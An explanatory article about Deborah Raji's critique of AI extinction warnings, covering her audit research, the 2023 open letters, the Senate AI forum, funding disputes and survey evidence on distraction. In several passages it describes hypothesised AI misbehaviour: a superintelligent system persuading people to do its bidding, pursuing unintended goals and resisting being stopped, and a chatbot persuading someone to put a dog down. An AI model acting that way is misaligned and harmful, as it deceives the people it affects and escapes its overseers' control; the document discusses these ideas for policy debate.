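# Inioluwa Deborah Raji's critique of existential-risk warnings about AI and of the AI safety movement

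## Who is Deborah Raji, and what did she say about the AI warnings of 2023?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji is a Nigerian-Canadian computer scientist who audits AI systems. An audit here means checking a system against a stated standard, with a result that people can use to hold someone responsible. For example, an auditor of facial recognition software can measure how often it gets a face wrong, and whose faces those are. Raji is best known for third-party audits, in which the auditors neither built the system nor depend on the company that did. In 2023 she also became a public critic of the worry that AI might drive humanity extinct.

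Her interest in the subject began in 2017, during an internship at the machine-learning company Clarifai, according to a profile for *TIME* (Shah, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). While helping to build a model that would flag images as unsuitable for the workplace, she had "an alarming realization" that it flagged people of colour more often than white people.

Raji then worked with Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab on an audit of facial recognition products from Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Face++ and Kairos. They found the products significantly less accurate on darker-skinned women than on white men. Their 2019 paper also examined whether companies improve their products after researchers publish the bad results and name the companies. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition business and Amazon stopped selling its product to police for a year. Campaigners and other researchers had also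 been pressing both companies, so it's hard to say how much the audits did by themselves.

At Google, she worked with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others to write a procedure for companies to audit their own systems. She was also a fellow of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. In a remark from that time, recorded in the AI Now Institute's *Skewed Grading Algorithms Fuel Backlash Beyond the Classroom*, she said that even when people object to a student-grading algorithm with good evidence, its defenders tend to hear a request for small fixes instead of reconsidering whether the system is fit for its purpose. She became a Mozilla fellow in 2020 and started a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021.

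Raji had written about language models before the warnings of 2023 began. Mozilla Foundation's *Deb Raji* lists an article she co-wrote for *WIRED* on 9 December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, about who should be held accountable for what happens when companies deploy such models.

### Existential risk and the two communities

In the debate about AI, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In the second case, people survive but can no longer correct or switch off the systems that run their world.

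The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is severe or existential risk from advanced AI. Many of them worry about what they call the alignment problem. Human aims are complicated and hard to write down exactly, so a very capable system might pursue a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, and might be too capable for anyone to stop. Others worry more about misuse, such as someone using AI to help engineer a pathogen. Many came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

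Raji belongs to the AI ethics community, the researchers and advocates who study discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and other harms of AI. They concentrate on present harms, meaning documented injuries from systems already in use, such as when a hospital's software misses a diagnosis or police arrest the wrong person because a program matched the wrong face.

These labels are rough. Plenty of people care about both sets of problems, and people in the safety movement have ethical reasons for what they do. The two groups differ more sharply in how much weight they give to harms nobody has yet observed than in whether they focus on the present or the future. Members of the ethics community also worry that a few technology companies will gather too much power, and much of that lies ahead. Raji doesn't reject the phrase "AI safety", and she has written a paper on what it ought to mean.

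### The three warnings of spring 2023

Before 2023 existential risk from AI was mostly a subject for specialists. Three events in under ten weeks changed that.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, now known as the pause letter. The signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. They warned that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer in artificial intelligence, resigns from Google*. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists among the lead signatories two prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak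 and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of March, and nearly 34,000 by December. A week after the letter was published, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing figure in the safety movement, went further and argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down AI development.

Geoffrey Hinton hadn't signed the pause letter. He had spent decades on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI, and had worked at Google for more than ten years. On 1 May the news broke that he was leaving so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was not protesting against Google. IET's *View from Washington* quotes his tweet that the company had "acted very responsibly". He was frightened by the prospect of machines much cleverer than people. In a passage that the technology blog Disconnect reproduced to dispute it,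 he asked readers to imagine something as far above human intelligence as humans are above frogs. He thought keeping it off the internet would not help, because it could still persuade people to do what it wanted.

Hinton's warm reception irritated people who remembered how others had been treated. In *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, Thalen contrasted the praise for him with the harassment that female colleagues had faced when they raised alarms years earlier. Gebru and Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team together, were the obvious cases. When CNN asked Hinton about the comparison, he said Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. He was publicly ranking the two communities' concerns, and he placed the work that Gebru and Raji had done together below his own concerns.

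The third and shortest warning was the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released on 30 May. It was a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which they explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and said they hoped to "open up discussion".

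More than 350 people signed, and the list differed from the pause letter's in a way that matters for Raji's critique, because it included the heads of the leading AI companies. Goudarzi (2023) names Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, along with Hinton. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. As Roose (2023) put it in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the industry leaders were warning about technology that they were building. They were also asking for less than the pause letter's signatories, who had called for a specific halt of a fixed length. A company could endorse the extinction statement and continue training its next model.

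A search found no response from Raji to the pause letter or to Hinton's resignation in those weeks, and what Gebru or other colleagues said at the time can't be taken as her view. In June 2023, the month after the extinction statement, she said that the "sci-fi narrative" "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start ...". Much of her argument was about which problems people know how to begin on, and she thought they did know how to begin on the failures of existing systems.

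### The Senate forum of 13 September 2023

That autumn she got the chance to argue the point in front of the people who had given the warnings. In June Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, had announced a series of "AI Insight Forums". He thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for the subject and wanted senators to hear from a wide range of experts at once. The first of the nine forums took place on 13 September.

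Schumer invited 22 guests. The list that CDIA compiled from news accounts includes Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also came. Raji was on the list as an AI researcher from Berkeley, along with Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, Janet Murguía of the civil rights group UnidosUS, and Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry. The balance of guests drew complaints before the meeting. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22.

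More than 65 senators attended, about two-thirds of the chamber. They could listen but not ask questions, and the organisers shut out the press. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. When Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. Miller reports that they agreed on little else. Some guests wanted Congress to create a new agency for AI, while others preferred to use existing bodies. No company offered any new commitment.

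There is no public transcript, so what people know about the day comes from participants and leaks. Musk made the most widely repeated remark. Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, cites a person in the room who said that Musk warned of risks to civilisation and described data centres so large that they would be visible from space. Musk also recounted a trip to China where he had warned senior officials about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Gates, by contrast, argued that AI could help with world hunger, according to Lazzaro (2023) in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*.

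Raji described the forum in an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 25 September. She said she had fact-checked the chief executives as they talked about what AI could do. According to Best of AI's digest of the interview, *An inside look at Congress’s first AI regulation forum* (2023), she worried that they were overhyping the technology and thought the day was more of a rallying exercise than a real discussion of policy. She wanted more people at such meetings who did not speak for a company. Her complaint about hype applies to promises that AI will feed the hungry as well as to warnings that it will end civilisation. Executives who make either claim are crediting AI with enormous power, and an auditor would want to see the evidence.

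She and Musk also had an exchange about driverless cars. Edgerton reports that Musk, who runs a car company that sells driving software, told senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to save their concern for what he called "deeper AI". The exchange illustrates the disagreement well. To someone in Raji's line of work, a self-driving car is a central case, because it is an AI system that a company has already put on a public road, where it can hit somebody and investigators can establish afterwards what went wrong.

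Raji told the magazine that the existential theme "played out less prominently than I anticipated", an observation that is less convenient for her own side. Miller's list of what the guests discussed supports it: election deepfakes, high-risk uses, the effect on jobs, national security, and privacy, including facial recognition. The headlines gave a different impression because Musk's remark about civilisation was what leaked. So on the one occasion when Raji could watch the warnings being raised alongside other concerns in front of most of the Senate, they didn't crowd those concerns out of the discussion. We can't infer much from this about what happened to attention elsewhere, or to money.

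This may be partly because Schumer had set aside a separate session for "doomsday scenarios", held on 6 December. Raji was not among its seventeen guests. Schumer opened it by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI ending in catastrophe. Several said zero. Russell, one of the lead signatories of the pause letter, noticed that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He also objected to the question, because he thinks the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Guests also argued over whether the main worry should be a future system with human-level abilities, or whether discrimination and disinformation could grow into large-scale dangers if nobody dealt with them now. Miller lists only two senators, besides the hosts, who attended any of the session.

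### The Atlantic essay and after

Raji also wrote about the September forum in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future". It was out by 5 October 2023, when the newsletter DINT's *Bringing Clarity to the AI Conversation with Tech Researcher Deb Raji* (2023) recommended it as "a solid read". The essay's title states her thesis, which is a claim about priority. Someone could accept that advanced AI might one day be catastrophic and still agree with Raji about what senators should work on first. But the word "imagined" also suggests that the forecasts rest on pictures of AI rather than evidence about it.

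It is unclear whether her view has changed since then. She has remained part of the public debate, and Apple TV's *The AI Doc* (2026) credits her as a participant. In the documentary, directed by Daniel Roher, a father-to-be sets out to learn what AI may do to the world. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Yudkowsky also appear. Her participation does not show that she now shares the existential fears the film discusses, and her 2023 statements remain the clearest guide to her position.

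Raji makes three arguments against the warnings. The first is that they overstate what AI can do, when many systems already in use fail at the job their makers sell them for. The second is that they suit the companies that build AI, an argument she made in an interview with the magazine *Jacobin*. The third is that they draw attention and money away from people AI is harming now.

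## Do extinction warnings overstate what AI systems can do?

Raji had worked out most of her first argument before anyone signed the pause letter. She argues, roughly, that companies exaggerate what their AI systems can do, and that many of those systems fail in use, most often for people who rarely appear in the data behind them. In her view, people who warn that AI will grow too powerful to control have taken the companies' marketing claims as fact and presented them as a danger.

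The last step is the weak one, because one company can oversell a facial recognition product while another builds something as powerful as it claims. So evidence about failing products, however good, supports the conclusion only if it is also evidence about the systems that worry the safety movement.

### Products that don't work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complained that researchers, journalists and lawmakers argue about whether AI is fair or trustworthy without first asking whether it works. They called a system functional if it does the job its makers sell it to do in the setting where people use it. They admitted that this is hard to define exactly, because a seller can set too low a standard or promise something nobody could deliver, so they studied failures instead. From a database of more than 800 incidents that journalists had helped compile,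 they kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a system sold as AI or as data-driven had failed and someone had reported harm, and sorted them into four classes.

Some systems attempt impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Better engineering could not have made it work, because faces carry no information about who will commit a crime. The software could only learn the bias in who gets labelled a criminal.

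Other cases are engineering failures, where the task was possible but the builders did it badly. In 2011 Idaho set out to use a formula to calculate Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them suddenly lost much of their allowance, the state refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret. A court forced the state to disclose it, revealing that the builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and built the formula on the rest.

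Post-deployment failures appear only once a system is in use. For example, Google's search engine used a language model that handled negation poorly. When someone searched for what to do during a seizure, the search engine returned a list of things *not* to do.

The last class is communication failures, in which the seller misleads the buyer. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition product. The product, on its default setting, wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence before accepting a match. But Amazon's own promotional material used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it hadn't known to change the default.

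Raji and her co-authors discussed existential risk in a single paragraph, where they called the fear of losing control of a very intelligent system "extremely premature". They argued that people who worry about giving an AI the wrong goal must be assuming that the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated goal, and that only choosing the goal is difficult. They also argued that AI can't be dangerous by working too well if it doesn't work at all. They called this kind of mistake "criti-hype", a term they took from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that inflates the thing it criticises.

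They made the same criticism of their own field. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, usually check whether it selects people from different groups at similar rates, but rarely check whether it can pick good employees.

I doubt anyone could read the 283 cases and still assume that an AI product works because someone is selling it. But Raji and colleagues' method can't support their opening claim that deployed systems "often do not work", because they picked cases in which the systems had failed. To find the failure rate, they would have needed a sample of all deployed systems. Some of the cases also don't involve machine learning, and a bad benefits formula in Idaho is very weak evidence about what a large neural network can or can't do.

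### The medical claims, checked

Two of the medical failures that Raji and colleagues list in their introduction are worth tracing to the studies they cite, because an injured patient is one of the clearest cases of present harm.

They write that algorithms for assigning hospital beds put healthy patients ahead of sick ones. The study they cite, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019), examined software that chose patients for a programme of extra care. The software used each patient's predicted future cost as a stand-in for need. But hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because, as Healthcare Dive reports, Black patients have poorer access to care and face discrimination. Black patients' scores were therefore too low. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that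 correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The detail about beds is wrong, but healthier white patients did get help ahead of sicker Black ones, and the harm was very large.

This case also counts against the paragraph on existential risk, where Raji and her co-authors treated badly chosen goals as a worry for some later period when AI works. This ordinary hospital software did what its makers told it to do, predicting costs quite accurately for both groups, but they had chosen the wrong target, and that choice had already hurt people. An article in Time uses what appears to be the same case to illustrate that nobody knows how to design AI that reliably behaves as intended, which is close to how alignment researchers describe their own problem.

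They cite a study of misdiagnosis by a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic had sold the tool to hundreds of hospitals. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Given one randomly chosen stay with sepsis and one without, the tool scored the stay with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. The tool missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

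That strongly supports the claim that a product can do much worse in a hospital than in its maker's figures. It doesn't support the paper's further claim that the tool discriminated against under-represented groups. Wong and colleagues reported poor "discrimination", a statistical term for how well a score separates the sick from the well, and Raji and colleagues appear to have read it in the everyday sense.

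Their other source for misdiagnosis is about IBM's Watson, whose documented fault was in recommending treatment, not in diagnosis. IBM had trained it partly on invented patients, and it gave "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations for treating cancer. The MD Anderson cancer centre spent $62 million on Watson before cancelling the project.

### What a test score measures

The gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan results is an example of a more general problem that Raji had written about a year before the functionality paper. A benchmark is a shared set of test questions, with a scoring method, that researchers use to compare systems. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected to treating a few benchmarks as measures of general ability. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* storybook about a museum that claims to hold everything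 in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

Their objection is about construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people say it measures. GLUE, a well-known benchmark for "general language understanding", began with an informal survey of the designers' colleagues, which produced 30 proposals. The designers discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks were all in English, and the designers had not chosen them by working out which skills a person needs to understand language and testing each one.

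ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, took its categories from a dictionary-like database that other researchers had built for another purpose. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States and roughly 1% each from China and India. A system can therefore score well on the "wedding" category and still fail to recognise most of the world's weddings.

Average scores also don't show how serious a system's errors are. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Microsoft nonetheless announced in January 2021 that beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, marked "an important milestone toward general AI".

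I think this argument is right and has held up better than the functionality paper's remarks on loss of control. But it doesn't show that AI systems lack general ability. If a test can't measure general ability, a high score on it is poor evidence either way. The benchmark paper explicitly sets aside the question of artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. It recommends using benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, and studying broader abilities through audits, error analysis and tests designed to provoke failures.

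### The danger of underclaiming

Sam Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, warned of the opposite error. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that his colleagues had become so wary of hype that they were making false claims about AI's limits. He was not answering Raji. He wrote before the functionality paper and the warnings of 2023, cited her benchmark paper without criticising it, and thanked her for conversations that shaped his ideas.

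One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study in which researchers fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding text to the passages. The best system there scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of the test. A 2019 system scored 69, yet people were still citing the old result as a fact about "current" AI. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference, and none had tested a model released after the summer of 2019. On one test of common sense, BERT, the model researchers studied most, did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model got 96%.

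Bowman thought underclaiming would do damage in two ways. If a company's system does what the company wants but harms other people, and critics say the system doesn't work, the company can see that they are wrong. It will then probably ignore them when they say, correctly, that the system is hurting people. Underclaiming also leaves everyone unprepared for more capable systems, which he thought could be catastrophic. He didn't regard the arguments for catastrophe as conclusive, but he thought nobody had yet refuted them and that even a small risk called for a dramatic response.

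He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say which model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was built to trick it. Raji's case studies do fairly well on the first point, since she and her co-authors usually name the product and describe what it did. Her conclusion about loss of control does badly on the second, because she reasons from welfare formulas and face matchers to what the most advanced AI might become without considering how much their capabilities differ.

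Kristian Lum put the point more bluntly in May 2023, the month of Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. She tweeted that the one existential risk she was sure language models posed was to the credibility of AI ethics, "if we keep pushing the snake oil narrative about them" (Lovely, 2024, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*). Lum is hard to dismiss as a friend of the industry, since Raji and her co-authors cite her research on predictive policing as evidence that some systems can't work. Her tweet didn't name Raji, but Raji had published the functionality paper in the field Lum was worried about.

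The same article gives a good example of what Lum feared, though from an industry scientist. In January 2022 Yann LeCun of Meta said that no system trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Lovely notes that ChatGPT's early model answered correctly at once when asked about this.

### What later evidence adds

When Lovely was reporting his article in 2023, several sceptics told him they had seen no convincing evidence that AI systems were becoming more autonomous. Their position was not unreasonable at the time, but it is no longer tenable.

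METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR (2025) put this at about an hour for the best model of the time and found that it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would reach about eight hours by December 2026. Most of the tasks involve software, so the benchmark paper's caution against inferring general ability from a score applies here too. A 50% success rate is also too low for important uses, such as in a hospital.

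Newer evidence from outside the laboratory complicates the idea that AI hurts people mainly by malfunctioning. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They made Raji's classes of failure more specific, adding for example "hallucination", where a model makes something up. They also had to add new categories, because most of the incidents came from how people had used the systems. Most incidents harmed someone who had never dealt with the AI directly.

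Malicious use was common in the incidents Li and colleagues studied. In 2022 Raji and her co-authors had suggested that fears of misuse rested partly on hyped accounts of what language models could do. That objection is weaker now. If a fraudster uses AI to imitate someone's voice, the victim suffers because the product works. Li and colleagues warn that their incidents are probably not representative, since they depend on what gets reported. They also assumed the worst when the outcome was unclear. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they assumed the advice was wrong. Their figures are therefore better evidence of the kinds of harm that reach the databases than of how common each kind is.

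People on both sides tend to confuse the claim that AI systems in use fail people, sometimes terribly, with the claim that the most advanced systems are, or soon will be, dangerously capable. Both claims can be true. The Michigan sepsis results don't measure how long a task a language model can finish. The failures that Raji documented are an excellent reason to distrust a company's account of its own product, but they are not a reason to dismiss the extinction warnings.

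Capability alone still doesn't establish that the warnings are right. A model that finishes a long programming task is following instructions, which doesn't show that a model would act against its developers' wishes or that people would be unable to stop it. Someone who forecasts extinction has to argue for both. Raji can fairly ask for that evidence, but she can't refute the warnings by pointing out that other systems don't work.

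The hospital can't rely on impressive results from the newest models either. A model that can work through a long programming task may still miss two-thirds of sepsis cases on a particular ward, and the hospital can only find out by testing it on that ward's patients.

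## Do the warnings serve the industry and draw attention and money from present harms?

Raji's second and third arguments are about the effects of the warnings, and those effects don't depend on whether the warnings are true. A company can profit from a true warning, for example. People who make these arguments often combine four claims that each need separate evidence: that companies spread the warnings on purpose, that the warnings draw money from work on present harms, that they draw attention from it, and that they help companies get more lenient laws.

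### What companies want

Raji suggested to the journalist Garrison Lovely, for the January 2024 *Jacobin* article, that technology giants who expect to be cast as the villain one way or another "would prefer for it to be abstract and long-term in timeline". That preference would make sense, because people can sue now over harms such as a misdiagnosis by a hospital's software, but not over a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

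Raji's claim is about which of two accusations a company would rather face. She did not say that companies had invented the risk, or that people who fear it are lying. Other critics have come closer to saying that. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told Lovely that she saw the existential narratives as "really a play to take all the air out of the room", so that nothing meaningful would happen in the present. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whom Religion News Service quotes, accept that some people who sign public statements about AI risk are sincere, but say that signing is "a running of the con" for others, such as Musk and Altman, who want investment in their AI ventures.

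Lovely counted signatures to test the idea of an industry campaign. Nearly 700 people had signed the extinction statement by the time he wrote, most of them academics. The only one who ran a publicly traded company was Dustin Moskovitz of the software firm Asana, who also finances Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety organisations. No Meta executive had signed, nor had anyone from Amazon, Apple, IBM or the leading makers of AI hardware. Lovely asked why the heads of the biggest firms hadn't signed if they wanted to spread the extinction narrative. He found Raji's narrower suggestion far more plausible.

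His count is good evidence against a campaign by the whole industry, but much weaker evidence about the companies closest to the subject, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Counting only the chief executives of listed companies also makes the industry look less involved than it was, because Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft had by then invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

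Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy, gave Lovely a different reply. She called the fear of extinction "a very anti-industry belief to have", because if companies are building something that will kill everyone, the law should restrict them very stringently. That does follow from the belief, but an executive can state the belief in public and then lobby against such restrictions.

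Altman's record in 2023 looks rather like that. In January he described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". In May he urged Congress to regulate the industry, but in his sworn testimony he didn't mention extinction when senators asked a similar question about the worst case. He also lobbied in Europe and threatened to leave if the rules became too onerous, but quickly withdrew the threat. Microsoft, meanwhile, was influential in a failed effort to keep models like the ones behind ChatGPT out of the EU's AI Act. By November Altman was saying that "current models are fine" and that heavy regulation probably wouldn't be necessary for the next couple of generations either.

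This fits Raji's suggestion, which would predict that a company welcomes rules for some future system and resists rules for the one it is selling. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made a similar distinction. It required companies to share safety test results only for models that were probably larger than any they had trained by then, and Myers West called thresholds of this kind a "massive carveout". There is another explanation for the threshold, though. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a think tank in the AI safety movement, told Lovely that he wanted some regulation of the most capable models already in use, but that requirements on systems nobody has built yet are a lot easier to get through politically.

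Not every company preferred to be accused of distant dangers rather than present harms. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative and "somewhat futuristic" predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges", which is very close to what Raji had said that June. Meta had an obvious interest in less talk of extinction, because it was training large models and the signatories of the pause letter wanted companies to stop doing so. The fact that Raji's argument suited Meta and the extinction warnings suit OpenAI is no reason to reject either.

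The dispute about whether AI executives are sincere has continued. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei urged the UN Security Council to adopt international standards for AI development. Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) quotes Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation. He said there was plenty of reason to be cynical about the chief executives, but that they were "sincere" in thinking they might lose control of the technology. Bender and Hanna would presumably not take his word for it, since they name him among the people who use the danger to attract funding. Raji's claim doesn't depend on whether the executives are sincere, because a person can sincerely hold a belief that is also convenient.

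### Who has the money

Raji told Lovely that much of the animosity between the AI safety movement and the AI ethics community exists because "one side has just way more money and power than the other side", which lets that side "push their agenda way more directly".

Lovely's figures only partly test this. By one estimate, AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022, four times as much as in 2020. Because the total includes start-ups, some of it may be investors' money rather than grants. Lovely found it difficult to get an equivalent figure for AI ethics, and without one nobody can say how large the gap was. His figures for people don't settle it either. A September 2022 estimate put full-time AI safety researchers at 400, and fewer than 900 people attended the main AI ethics conference in 2023, but attendees don't necessarily work on the subject full time.

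He also compared both communities with the industry, whose lobbying spending far exceeds what either of them spends. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, reported roughly $94 million of AI lobbying in the first quarter of 2023. That figure probably includes a lot of lobbying on other subjects, because organisations that lobby the US government disclose a single total, not broken down by subject. LobbyControl's estimate of €113 million a year for the EU covers technology firms' lobbying on all subjects. A search found no comparable totals for 2025 or 2026, and these figures predate most of the AI industry's growth.

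Raji is probably right about the funding gap, but the gap doesn't show that one side's money was taken from the other. Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, and if it hadn't funded work on extinction risk, the money might have gone to global health or farm animal welfare rather than to audits of facial recognition. To show diversion, someone would need to find funders who moved their money from work on present harms to work on extinction risk.

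The publicly known grants don't show that the warnings drew money from work on present harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites a December 2023 review by Erich Grunewald of what happened to AI ethics after the warnings. Grants made after the warnings are mostly larger than earlier ones. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say over how long.

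Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings. The Algorithmic Justice League might also have received even more money without them. But funding for AI ethics did not collapse in 2023.

Many technology companies had cut their AI ethics teams by the time Lovely wrote, but that doesn't mean they had decided to work on preventing extinction instead. A Google researcher told Lovely that people there "don't talk about long-term risk" in the office, and that the company cared about building the technology and about safety in the sense of keeping it legal and inoffensive. DeepMind's ethics board, whose members included a prominent researcher on existential risk, met only once, in 2015.

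### Whether people stop caring about present harms

In June 2023, Raji complained that science-fiction stories distract people from problems they could start working on today. The best direct test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

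Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

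Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each of several outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. When researchers test that many hypotheses, a few will look significant by chance, so they also calculated adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard.

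The existential headlines did raise concern about existential risk. On a five-point scale, people who had read them rated AI's capability to cause such outcomes 0.28 points higher than the control group in the first study and 0.25 points higher in the third. The effects on immediate harms were smaller and less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
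| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these six effects is negative, the direction expected if the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result just missed the usual cut-off of 0.05 after adjustment, and it did not appear in the larger third study. The only clearly significant effect is positive, as extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

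So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make members of the public forget about bias or job losses. The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which the text describes more carefully as no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. Some readers dropped this caution, and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

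The experiments can't prove that, because a person filling in a survey can rate every risk at nine out of ten. But a Senate committee has a limited number of hearings, and a newspaper that runs a front page about extinction can't use the same space for a wrongful arrest. The design of the experiments excludes this displacement, since nobody in the existential group lost a story about present harms that the control group read. They also measured what people thought right after reading five headlines, not after a year of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people treat AI as human, reaches about the right conclusion, which is that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

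There is less evidence about institutions. Grunewald looked at Google searches and found that interest in most AI ethics researchers and organisations was at least as high after the spring of 2023 as before it. Searches for Raji rose by 0.3 standard deviations. When Grunewald tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of the general boom in AI, the estimate for Raji was slightly negative but couldn't be distinguished from zero. Copyright was the clearest exception, with an estimated fall of 0.3 standard deviations, though people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The method assumes that nothing else was driving both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and Grunewald treated the estimates as weak evidence.

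The evidence from governments in 2023 is mixed. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the risks of very large models, and Raji found existential risk less prominent at the Senate forum than she had expected. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November supports her critique more strongly. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle those problems. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it still meant that ministers spent most of the sessions on risk discussing other subjects.

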